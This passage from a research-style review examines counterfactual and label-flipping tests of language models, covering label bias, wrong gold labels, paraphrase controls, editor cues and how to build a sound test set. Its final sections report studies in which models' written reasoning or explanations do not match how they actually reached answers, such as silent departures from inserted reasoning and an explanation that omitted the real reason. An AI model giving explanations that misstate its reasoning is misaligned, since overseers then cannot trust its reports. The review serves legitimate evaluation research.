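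The sample is even smaller than it looks, because each set of 20 comes from five tables. All four of Sonnet's errors after extreme changes came from one table of country populations. In a pilot study question about that table, Ren set Egypt's population to 12 and left Yemen's at about 25 million. Sonnet looked up both numbers with a tool and received them correctly, but in all three runs it still answered that Egypt had more people. It may have taken the 12 for an obvious mistake, which would be sensible outside a test, but it gave this answer even when the question began "According to the table below".

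Three-way scoring would be more informative on ContraTable's open questions, because a model that picks the wrong capital has many cities to choose from and would rarely give the real one by accident. The one-for-one exchange keeps Oslo in the altered table, so a model could occasionally give it by reading the wrong row, but too rarely to matter.

### One question in two forms

Label bias is still possible in ContraTable when the answer is yes or no, as in the level 3 question about continents. Suppose a player's club and country of citizenship are both in Europe in the real world, but the altered tables put that country in Africa. The yes/no version asks whether the club and the country are on the same continent, and an open version asks which continent the tables list for each.

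| Model | Yes/no version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the tables | No | Europe and Africa |
| Recalls the real facts | Yes | Europe and Europe |
| Reads the tables but leans towards "yes" | Yes | Europe and Africa |

The yes/no version can't distinguish recall from a lean towards "yes", but the open version can, because it has no "yes" to prefer.

This works only if the model uses its memory equally in both forms, which it may not. In Ren's pilot study, Sonnet without tools looked up a population correctly in all three runs, but got a yes/no question about a population threshold wrong in all three. By the table above, that would count as label bias. But Sonnet could also look up the populations of Egypt and Yemen and then ignore them when comparing the two, so it may use its memory only when it makes the comparison.

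As with claims, a flip in the opposite direction settles the question. Here, that requires a second player with two continents in the real world and one in the altered tables. For questions like the one about Egypt and Yemen, the equivalent test is to swap the order of the names, because Sonnet's wrong answer was also the first option offered.

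## Errors that come from the altered test set itself

A model's accuracy can change after an edit even if the model has no label bias and recalls none of the test items. The new gold label may be wrong, or the new item may be harder or easier to judge. Some models also change their answers after any rewording, and editors can add cues of their own.

### Wrong gold labels

Gupta and colleagues' annotators checked one another's labels for the rewritten InfoTabS tables and found 88.45% correct for the training items and 86.57% for α1. That leaves about 102 wrong labels among the 885 training items and 127 among the 942 α1 items. A model that answered every item correctly would therefore score only 88.45% and 86.57%.

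An imperfect model loses less, because a wrong label sometimes turns one of its errors into a "correct" answer. Suppose a dataset has two labels, a share $q$ of the gold labels is correct and the model's true accuracy is $a$. If the model's errors have nothing to do with the label errors, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

The full model got about 72% of the original α1 items right. With $a = 0.72$ and $q = 0.8657$, the measured accuracy would be 66%, a loss of 6 points. The loss could reach 10 points because InfoTabS also has a neutral label, which makes a wrong answer less likely to match a wrong gold label by chance. Wrong labels could explain 6 to 10 of the 28 points that the model lost on flipped tables. This estimate is probably too high, because label errors can lower accuracy from one version to the other only if the two differ in label quality, and the original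 labels also contain errors. The human majority matched the original labels for only 84% of all α1 claims.

Failed flips, edits that leave the correct answer unchanged, are especially misleading because a model that reads the table well keeps its answer, which looks just like bias or recall. If failed flips are more common in one direction, even a perfect model seems to favour a label. Model-written edits could easily cause this imbalance. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) checked 300 items with claims from each of several models. They agreed with all of GPT-4's contradicted claims but only 84% of its entailed ones, and with 98% and 73% for Llama 2. If edits had the same error rates as GPT-4's claims, a perfect model would score 100% on flips to "contradicted" and 84% on flips to "entailed".

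Checking labels by hand is slow, so researchers often ask another language model whether a label has flipped. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Truth or Twist?*. Five models edited news articles, film reviews and SNLI items to change their labels, and a range of judge models labelled the results. For comparison, 90 people labelled samples of 45 edited items. Even the best judge's estimate of how many labels had flipped differed from the human figure by 22.78 points on average.

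The direction of the error depended on the dataset. With one of the two editing methods, Qwen2.5-7B judged that its own edits had changed the label of 86% of film reviews and 56% of SNLI items, while people judged that the edits had changed 62% and 100%. A researcher therefore can't correct a judge by adding or subtracting the same amount for every dataset.

Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. The model judges' figures seem to cover larger sets of edits, and a human figure near 60% from 45 items has a margin of error of about 14 points. People are also an imperfect standard. Their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet in their final verdict every SNLI edit in the samples had changed the label. Wang and colleagues suspect that inserted keywords swayed them. The model judges were open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, so newer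 models may do better.

Keeping only the edits that change a classifier's answer would be worse. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, had models revise their edits until a classifier gave the new label. On the first try, fewer than 30% of the edits to SNLI evidence achieved this. Either the other edits had failed to change the correct answer, or the classifier had ignored a successful change. A bias test exists to find the second kind of case, so throwing those items away would remove the evidence. (Wang, Wang and Feldhus wanted to explain the classifier's answers, for which their method makes sense.)

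Human checks of some recent edits are more encouraging. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026), a model rewrote situations so that a different action became the best choice, and two annotators ended up accepting 83 of 88. But they were judging a proposed answer, and it is easier to accept an answer than to reach it independently. A stricter test is to have annotators label each item without seeing its gold label.

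When there isn't time to check every item, the ones that strong models get wrong are a good place to start. *Tampered ML* (2026) took this approach for a test in which models compare research designs with copies containing an inserted flaw. Where at least two of three leading models had answered correctly, reviewers found 82 of 88 altered designs valid, a much higher rate than for the other items. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of the remaining items, because removing bad items only where models failed inflates every score.

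Label errors matter most when models have similar scores. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), correcting labels and removing ambiguous items changed the ranking of four fact-checking models whose scores were close.

### Items that become harder, easier or absurd

An edit can add a step that the researcher didn't intend to test. In one kind of letter puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet so that models couldn't rely on its familiar order, and GPT-3 did worse. They saw this as grounds to doubt that GPT-3 could reason by analogy about unfamiliar material.

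Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, object that the shuffled puzzles also require counting. To find the next letter, or the one after that, a model has to work out positions in an arbitrary list. GPT-4 did worse than people on these puzzles, but about as well when it could run code and used it to find the positions. That supports the objection, although GPT-4 could also write out its reasoning when it had code, and had to give only the answer when it didn't.

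Edits to claims about tables can have the same problem. Changing "The movie has a length of 138 minutes" to "The movie is under two hours long" flips the label but also adds a conversion from hours to minutes.

Other edits produce nonsense. In an example from *Truth or Twist?*, a model tried to turn a baseball report into business news. In the edited version, the pitcher Randy Johnson "struck out 14 deals", and his team ended a losing streak in the stock market by beating the New York Mets 2-0. A classifier could reasonably still label this text as sports.

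Editing can also make items too easy. *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) reports that models often scored higher on test items edited by GPT-4o than on the originals, possibly because the edits were too obvious. If a test set flips labels in only one direction, such a rise could be mistaken for a bias towards the new label.

Hodel and West tested people on the same altered items, which is a useful control but misses steps that are hard only for models, as counting was for GPT-4. Researchers can test those steps separately. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) includes questions about which letter comes before a given one in the altered alphabet. For a table, researchers can similarly ask for the film's running time. If a model answers "95 minutes" but still accepts the 138-minute claim, it can read the altered cell, so the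 error has another cause.

People can also judge the quality of each edit directly. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), three postgraduate researchers assessed 92 edits to 10 papers against a list of requirements for a good edit.

### Answers that change after any edit

Models sometimes change their answers when only the wording changes. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show how easily researchers can mistake this for a reaction to the edited fact. They took 919 medical exam questions from MedQA in which the patient's gender shouldn't matter and swapped all the gendered words. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters changed 14.9% of its answers, which could be mistaken for gender bias, but it also changed 14.1% when they reworded a sentence without changing its meaning. The difference is about seven questions, which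 chance could easily produce (p = 0.27).

A DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), so gender may have had a small effect on the model's answers, though one far smaller than 7.4%.

Comparing the effect of an edit with that of a paraphrase is fair only if both change a similar share of the text. On a question about whether patients could manage at home, Llama 3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words), and 14% when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measured the share of tokens that each edit changed and had GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changed the same share, to within half a percentage point where possible. For one patient, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching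 paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

They then compared the two edits item by item. Let $p_i$ be the original prompt, $p_i'$ the version with the targeted edit and $p_i''$ the paraphrase. If $d$ measures how far the model's answer probabilities move, the extra effect of the targeted edit is

$$\Delta_i = d(p_i, p_i') - d(p_i, p_i'')$$

A paired t-test checks whether the average $\Delta_i$ is above zero. Pairing helps because some questions are unstable after any edit, and much of that instability cancels in the subtraction. For the share of changed answers, Yang and colleagues instead repeatedly drew random samples of the questions and counted how often the targeted edit failed to change more answers than the paraphrase.

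MedPerturb reported that models' treatment advice depended on patients' gender and style of writing. A later re-analysis used this approach on 100 patient descriptions and ran 120 tests, one for each combination of three yes/no questions, four kinds of edit, two Llama models and five measures of change. Only five tests were significant after correction for the number of tests, and all five involved the smaller model and colourful language, such as added exclamations.

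The figure of 5 out of 120 overstates the amount of evidence, because the five measures describe the same 24 comparisons, two of which gave significant results. Small effects are easy to miss with 100 descriptions. On one question, the smaller model answered "yes" to 99 of the 100 originals, which left little room to detect a change. Paraphrases that accidentally alter the meaning could also hide a real effect. The method still detects strong effects. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender and asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than after a paraphrase.

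That last check is effectively a label-flipping test, and the same comparison works for other flipped items. The right control is a label-preserving edit of the same size. Here the answer should change after the flip, so it is a sign of a fault if the flip has little more effect than the control. Let $F$ be the share of answers that change after the flip and $K$ the share that change after the control. A perfect model has $F = 1$ and $K = 0$, and the gap $F - K$ estimates how much the model responds to the fact itself.

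Suppose a model ignores the edited fact but randomly switches its answer on 15% of items after any edit. If it gets 80% of the originals right on a two-label test, its accuracy after the flip is

$$0.85 \times 0.20 + 0.15 \times 0.80 = 0.29$$

Random switching adds 9 points to the model's score, which would otherwise be 20%. Those points could be mistaken for use of the evidence, but the model also switches on 15% of the controls, so $F - K = 0$. A paired test of the gap is still worth running, but the size of the gap is more informative because any model that uses the evidence at all should pass the test.

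Paraphrasing is a natural control for an edited claim. For an edited table, a better control is a similar change to a cell that the claim doesn't depend on. Controls can be faulty too, so they need checking. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one model write label-preserving edits and a second model check whether each edit kept the relation between claim and evidence. The first model then revised the edits that failed.

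### Cues that the editors add

Editing can leave patterns that a model could use to identify the altered claims without using the evidence. A person who edits claims to make them false may keep using the same word, and a program that replaces 100,000 with a random number will rarely produce a round one.

To check for this, researchers can train a claim-only model on some of the original and altered examples and test it on the rest. A claim-only model trained on the old dataset isn't enough, because it has learned only the old cues. Both versions of a pair should go in either the training or the test portion. Otherwise the model may learn that the 138-minute claim is entailed, give the same label to the nearly identical 95-minute claim and score below chance, which could hide a real cue. If the split is done this way and the two labels are balanced, accuracy clearly above 50% means that the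 label can be predicted from the claim's wording.

Word counts can identify the cue. Proebsting and Poliak list the words for which at least 80% of the claims containing them have the same label, starting with the most frequent. A simple classifier that looked for only ten words labeled more than 60% of the claims correctly in each model-written set, but on human-written SNLI claims it barely did better than always guessing the most common label.

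For rare words, a high percentage may be luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a test that allows for this:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

$n$ is the number of times the word appears, $\hat p$ is the share of those cases with a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without a cue, which is ½ for two balanced labels. If "only" appears in 40 claims and 30 of them are contradicted, $z$ is 3.2. That would be strong evidence of a cue if "only" were the single word chosen in advance. But a researcher who tests 1,000 words at the 1% level needs a $z$ of about 4.3 to allow for the number of tests, so this method can miss a real cue in a small test set. Adding more items from the same editors makes the cue easier to detect but doesn't remove it.

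If only the tables change and the set includes both versions of each item, a claim-only model can't exceed 50% accuracy, as on a mirrored test set. The tables may still contain cues to the label. For example, if every flip goes from entailed to contradicted, any sign of editing in a table reveals the answer. Training a table-only model checks for this problem, and flipping labels in both directions largely prevents it.

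### Building a sound test set

The following steps guard against these errors in a two-label test.

1. **Flip in both directions.** Start with equal numbers of entailed and contradicted items, flip each one and keep the pairs together. Edit the table instead of the claim where possible. With 100 pairs per direction, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, and with 400 it is about 5. For three labels, *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) offers a model, in which workers revised SNLI claims or evidence towards each of the other two labels.
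2. **Add a matched control.** Give every original a label-preserving edit of the same kind and size as its flip.
3. **Have people label every version.** At least two people should do this without seeing the gold labels. If they reject one version, repair it or drop the whole group. Record their accuracy on originals, flips and controls separately.
4. **Look for new cues.** Train claim-only and table-only models on the originals and flips. Leave out the controls, which repeat the original labels and would upset the balance.
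5. **Report results by label and direction.** Give the accuracy on originals, flips and controls for each direction, along with pair consistency and the gap $F - K$.

For *Hulk*, this produces six items.

| Version | Length in the claim | Running time in the table | Budget in the table | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 138 minutes | 138 minutes | $137 million | Entailed |
| Flip | 138 minutes | 95 minutes | $137 million | Contradicted |
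| Control | 138 minutes | 138 minutes | $94 million | Entailed |
| Original | 95 minutes | 138 minutes | $137 million | Contradicted |
| Flip | 95 minutes | 95 minutes | $137 million | Entailed |
| Control | 95 minutes | 138 minutes | $94 million | Contradicted |

A model that always answers "entailed" gets one of the two flips right, while a model that recalls the real film gets both wrong.

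## How the cases differ and what they show about reasoning

The six main experiments changed different parts of their test items, so a good score means something different in each. The last column of the table lists the explanations that high scores on both the original and altered items would rule out.

| Experiment | What changed | Direction of the flips | Paired? | Ruled out by high scores on both versions |
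|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niven and Kao (arguments) | The claim | Both, since the two warrants swap roles | Yes | Cues in the reason and warrants |
| Schuster and colleagues (FEVER) | Claim and evidence | Both | Yes, in groups of four | Cues in the claim, prior knowledge, label bias |
| Gupta and colleagues (InfoTabS, rewritten tables) | The table | Both | Yes | Cues in the claim, prior knowledge, label bias |
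| Akhtar and colleagues (numerical probes) | Mostly the claim | Not reported for claims, both for tables | Doubtful | Label bias |
| Aarnes and Setty (NumPert) | The number in the claim | True to false only | Yes, but compared by totals | Label bias |
| Wang and Liu (ContraTable) | Most facts in a database | No labels for open questions | Same wording, sometimes different names | Prior knowledge |

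Low scores are harder to interpret because several faults can produce the same wrong answer. Some researchers nevertheless conclude from them that the model does not reason.

### From a wrong answer to a lack of reasoning

Gupta and colleagues assume that any system that reasons from evidence will respond predictably to controlled changes in its inputs. A wrong response is then a sign that such reasoning is absent. Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

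1. A system that reasons from the evidence changes its answer when the evidence calls for it.
2. The edit changed the correct answer and nothing else that matters.
3. The model did not change its answer.
4. So on these items, the model did not reason from the evidence.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true, but each of them can fail.

Keeping the old answer is sometimes reasonable, as when a reader takes an unemployment rate of −4% for a misprint of 4%. That reader has reasoned from both the evidence and background knowledge. A reader has to change the answer only if the task makes clear that they should treat the evidence as correct.

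*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 158 simple Chinese puzzles, each with a phrase changed so that it needed a different solution. One original puzzle asks when two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other will meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. A model might take the change for a mistake, so in a second run the prompt guaranteed that the problems were correct and asked for a literal reading.

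Averaged over their 25 model settings, this instruction raised accuracy on the altered puzzles from 21% to 26% and lowered it on the originals from 73% to 70%. OpenAI's o1 gained most on the altered puzzles, from 30% to 41%, but still scored 86% on the originals. So the models' assumption that the changes were misprints explains only a small part of the gap, at least for these models from early 2025 and before. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's accuracy on the originals from 82% to 44%, and Yan and colleagues found that models often became too strict about wording, for example by questioning what "fair" means instead of saying whether a game is fair.

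Something close to label bias may also explain part of the gap. The collection includes 32 puzzles with no solution, and many models, including DeepSeek-R1, recognised fewer than 10% of such puzzles as unsolvable. Always offering a solution would lose a model up to 20 points on the altered puzzles, however well it read them.

A system that reasons from the evidence can still make mistakes, so one wrong answer is only weak evidence of label bias, while many wrong answers are stronger evidence. If a careful reasoner gets 10% of items wrong, independently of one another, the chance that it gets more than 20 out of 100 wrong is below 1 in 1,000. This calculation is only useful with a realistic error rate for the altered items, which is best estimated by measuring errors on label-preserving edits of the same difficulty.

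A model can also get an altered item wrong without repeating the old answer. Suppose the altered table gives a film's length as 95 minutes and the model answers 59. That answer is wrong, but the model did respond to the change.

### Mathematics problems with new answers

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that an edit changes nothing else that matters. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when this assumption fails. Mathematically trained PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 competition problems from the hardest level of the MATH dataset. Both edits change the answer. The simple edit usually changes some numbers, so the original method still works. The hard edit is about as small on the page, but it requires a different, more difficult method.

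| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

o1-mini was as accurate on the simple edits as on the originals, so it must have worked those answers out in some way. Recalling answers would have failed on both kinds of edit. Its loss of 16 points on the hard edits is more ambiguous, because those problems were meant to be harder.

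Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models to estimate how much of that loss came from memorisation. They attribute about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. The rest were ordinary mistakes, such as missed cases and bad arithmetic. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that most of o1-mini's failures on the hard edits did not come from memorisation.

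One of their examples shows both kinds of error. Ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The chance that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the first and third must each sit next to the second. There are 720 ordered choices of three people, and 20 of them qualify (ten people for the middle seat, two orders for the neighbours), so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In 30% of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one. With only one attempt, chance would have determined whether the model appeared to reason or recite.

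The evidence of memorisation is much stronger for some weak models. MetaMath-13B scored 32.3% on original problems from the dataset's training portion and 7.3% on their simple edits. On problems from the test portion, it scored 5.2% on the originals and 7.8% on the simple edits. The edits did not lower its score on the test problems, which it had probably never trained on, so its success on the training problems seems to have come almost entirely from memory.

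### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

An earlier study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), changed the rules of a task instead of the facts in an item. It tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 on eleven familiar tasks, each in its usual form and in an altered one. For example, 25 + 36 is 61 in base 10 but 62 in base 9, where a digit carries over at nine. Other altered tasks used a programming language that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, or a chessboard with the knights and bishops swapped.

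A model might fail such a task because it didn't understand the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question that depends on the rule, which they call a comprehension check. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones.

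The altered tasks may simply have been harder, and Wu and colleagues admit that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Their arithmetic results partly address this concern, because all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing texts, so familiarity explains this order better than difficulty does. Adding up to 16 worked examples to GPT-4's prompt narrowed the gaps between base 10 and bases 9, 11 and 16, but the gaps remained large.

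On most altered tasks, though, the models did better than chance, and models that were stronger on the ordinary version were usually stronger on the altered one too. These results don't support the view that the models only recited. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum and can occur together. In their logic task, all the models were more often right when the correct answer agreed with the truth value they already assigned to the conclusion. Such a model can follow the premises and still be biased towards the answer it would give without them.

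The letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet come from a separate dispute over whether GPT models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues attribute GPT-4's failures to trouble with counting. They also report that 46% of its errors followed a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in an earlier study. On the other side of the dispute, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that GPT models did worst when symbols replaced the letters, while people still did well on the simplest problems. When symbols replaced the digits in number puzzles, however, performance changed little for either people or models. A change of symbols can therefore hurt a model on one task but have little effect on a closely related one.

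All of these models are several generations old, but some newer small models show the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8% to 41.2% on problems with contrary-to-fact rules, and a 3-billion-parameter model from 64.2% to 36.0%. Neither result is much evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

### Failing some items and lacking an ability

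Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion applies only to the items tested. People are a clear example, because they also fail in systematic ways.

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered 30 popular riddles so that the straightforward answer became correct. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the answer no longer depends on the horse's name.

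| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| 100 adults | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The adults got half of the real riddles wrong, often because they read them too literally, but that doesn't show that adults can't reason. The models' failures on the altered riddles, which mostly came from looking for a trick that wasn't there, shouldn't be taken to show that models can't reason either. Ending a question with "How is that possible?" also encourages looking for a trick, although most of the adults resisted doing so.

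Fascendini and colleagues got better evidence of recall than the scores provide by giving each model the first 40% of every real riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Models tended to be more accurate on the riddles they knew by heart and less accurate on the altered versions of those riddles. Difficulty alone wouldn't produce that pattern, since there is no obvious reason for the altered versions of well-known riddles to be harder than the others.

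The comparison with people is not quite even, because the researchers excluded trials in which a person already knew the riddle, while the models probably knew most of the riddles. The models also had to give one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, and the researchers did not test them in extended reasoning mode. Among the nine models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop and averaged 91% over both kinds of riddle. So by early 2026 the weakness was common in quick answers but far from universal.

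A wrong final answer can also follow much valid reasoning. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles and had GPT-4o classify the individual steps in 50 solutions by five open models, including Llama 3.1 and a small Qwen 2.5. About half of the steps were logically sound, although the best of the five models gave only 74 correct final answers. The share of sound steps is approximate, because GPT-4o's classifications matched human ones only 71% of the time. Still, it is too blunt to say that a model "did not reason from the evidence" when its solution first goes wrong at, for example, the third step.

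### Why passing shows less

A model that changes its answer correctly is not necessarily reasoning. We can infer from a failure to change that a model isn't reasoning if we assume that all models that reason respond to the evidence. To infer reasoning from success, we would have to assume that only those models do, but some shortcuts also respond to the evidence. For example, a rule that counts the words shared by claim and evidence passes many of the altered items in Schuster and colleagues' set.

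Training on edited examples can teach a model a simple rule for handling those edits. Qwen3-8B, for example, seems to have learned from Aarnes and Setty's edits to check only whether two numbers were close. BERT's gains from training on negated claims and the retraining tests on InfoTabS raise similar doubts about what the models learned. A model's high score on the kinds of edits it was trained on may therefore show only that it has learned how those edits work.

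Success is also weak evidence of how a model reached its answer, even for a model with no special training. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, examined 3,528 solutions to hard science and mathematics problems by eleven models. Three of the eleven, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, also judged whether each solution derived its answer or reached it by guessing, searching or fitting a remembered formula, though none judged its own solutions. Among correct answers, the judges flagged 8.2% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's as not derived, compared with 21.0% for GPT-5.5, 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1.

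Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because, in a sample checked by experts, the judges missed more shortcuts than they falsely reported. This reasoning holds only when shortcuts are common. The judges caught 61% of the shortcuts in the sample and wrongly flagged 17% of the valid solutions. At those rates, if a model used shortcuts in 10% of its solutions, the judges would flag 21%. The true error rates probably vary (the judges flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems), so the real figures could be higher or lower than the published ones.

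Some of the flagged methods are also legitimate. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut that avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer correct.

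This kind of search would still work on most altered problems. If a researcher changed the 32-digit number, the same procedure would find the new primes. Huang and colleagues did not let their models run code because a brute-force program can solve many of the altered problems. An altered item can show that the answer depends on the problem as stated, but not whether the model derived the answer or searched for it. That difference may not matter to someone who only needs claims checked against tables.

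The best defense of the models is that shortcuts become less plausible as the models succeed on more kinds of edits. A model that relies on word overlap may answer correctly when nationalities are swapped, but it will answer incorrectly when an edit keeps all the words and reverses who did what. Checking whether two numbers are close fails when one of them is a limit. Deleting the relevant row makes "neutral" the correct label, which neither rule would reliably produce. A single rule that handled all these edits would have to do much of what a careful reader does, and at some point there would be little reason to call it a shortcut.

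This reply is convincing when the test set includes different kinds of edits. A thousand items that each swap a nationality still test only one rule. The model should also not have trained on similar edits, and it should do well on each kind separately, since a good average can hide complete failure on one kind. The case is stronger still if different people wrote the edits, because each editor leaves different cues. Under those conditions, high pair consistency is a good sign that the model has a general ability to use the evidence, but it doesn't show what steps the model takes.

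### Testing the reasoning itself

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which allows a more direct test. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) inserts flawed reasoning at the start of the model's own and examines how the model continues. Its 7,186 items cover seven tasks, including claims about scientific tables. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed passages, each of which leads to a particular wrong answer. The paper counts only cases where that answer differs from the one the model's reasoning reached without the inserted passage.

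They call a model faithful on an item if it meets three conditions. Its reasoning and answer must agree in the ordinary run. They must also agree after the insertion, unless the model openly identifies the flaw that made it change course. Finally, the insertion must change the position taken in either the new reasoning or the answer. With $\chi(o)$ and $\chi(o')$ equal to 1 when the ordinary and altered outputs are consistent, and $\kappa$ equal to 1 when the insertion has an effect, the score is

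$$\text{RF} = \mathbb{1}\left[\chi(o)=1 \;\wedge\; \chi(o')=1 \;\wedge\; \kappa(o,o')=1\right]$$

Suppose the table gives 95 minutes and the model, without the inserted passage, rejects the claim of 138 minutes. The passage contains a misreading of the table and ends with the conclusion that the table entails the claim.

| What the model does next | Its answer | Faithful by the formula? |
|---|---|---|
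| Continues the flawed reasoning and follows it | Entailed (wrong) | Yes |
| Continues the flawed reasoning but ignores it in the answer | Contradicted (right) | No |
| Points out the misreading and returns to its first view | Contradicted (right) | No |

The middle row is interesting because the written reasoning can't have produced the correct answer. The last row is a problem for the measure. The model behaved well, but its reasoning and answer both ended up the same as in the ordinary run, so by the formula the insertion had no effect.

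Han and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models and found 49.7% of outputs unfaithful. This doesn't mean that the models failed to reason in half of the cases, because of the problem in the last row and because a faithful model can follow bad reasoning to a wrong answer. But inconsistency after the insertion was the most common fault, followed by a lack of effect, so silent departures from the written reasoning seem frequent. Scores ranged from 26% for Magistral-Small to 73% for Qwen3-32B, and averaged 58% on tables and 28% on mathematics. Once Han and colleagues allowed for differences between models and tasks, accuracy had no clear relation to faithfulness. A model's score on altered tables therefore doesn't show whether the explanation it prints beside each answer is faithful.

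The test doesn't transfer easily to closed models, whose makers often prevent outsiders from editing the reasoning. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a method that needs only the answers and explanations. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for yes/no judgements such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with an explanation. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

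$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the score is 25%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations helped predict how they would respond to a change. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger.

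Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The swap revealed a reason that the explanation had left out, although the original answer had looked principled.
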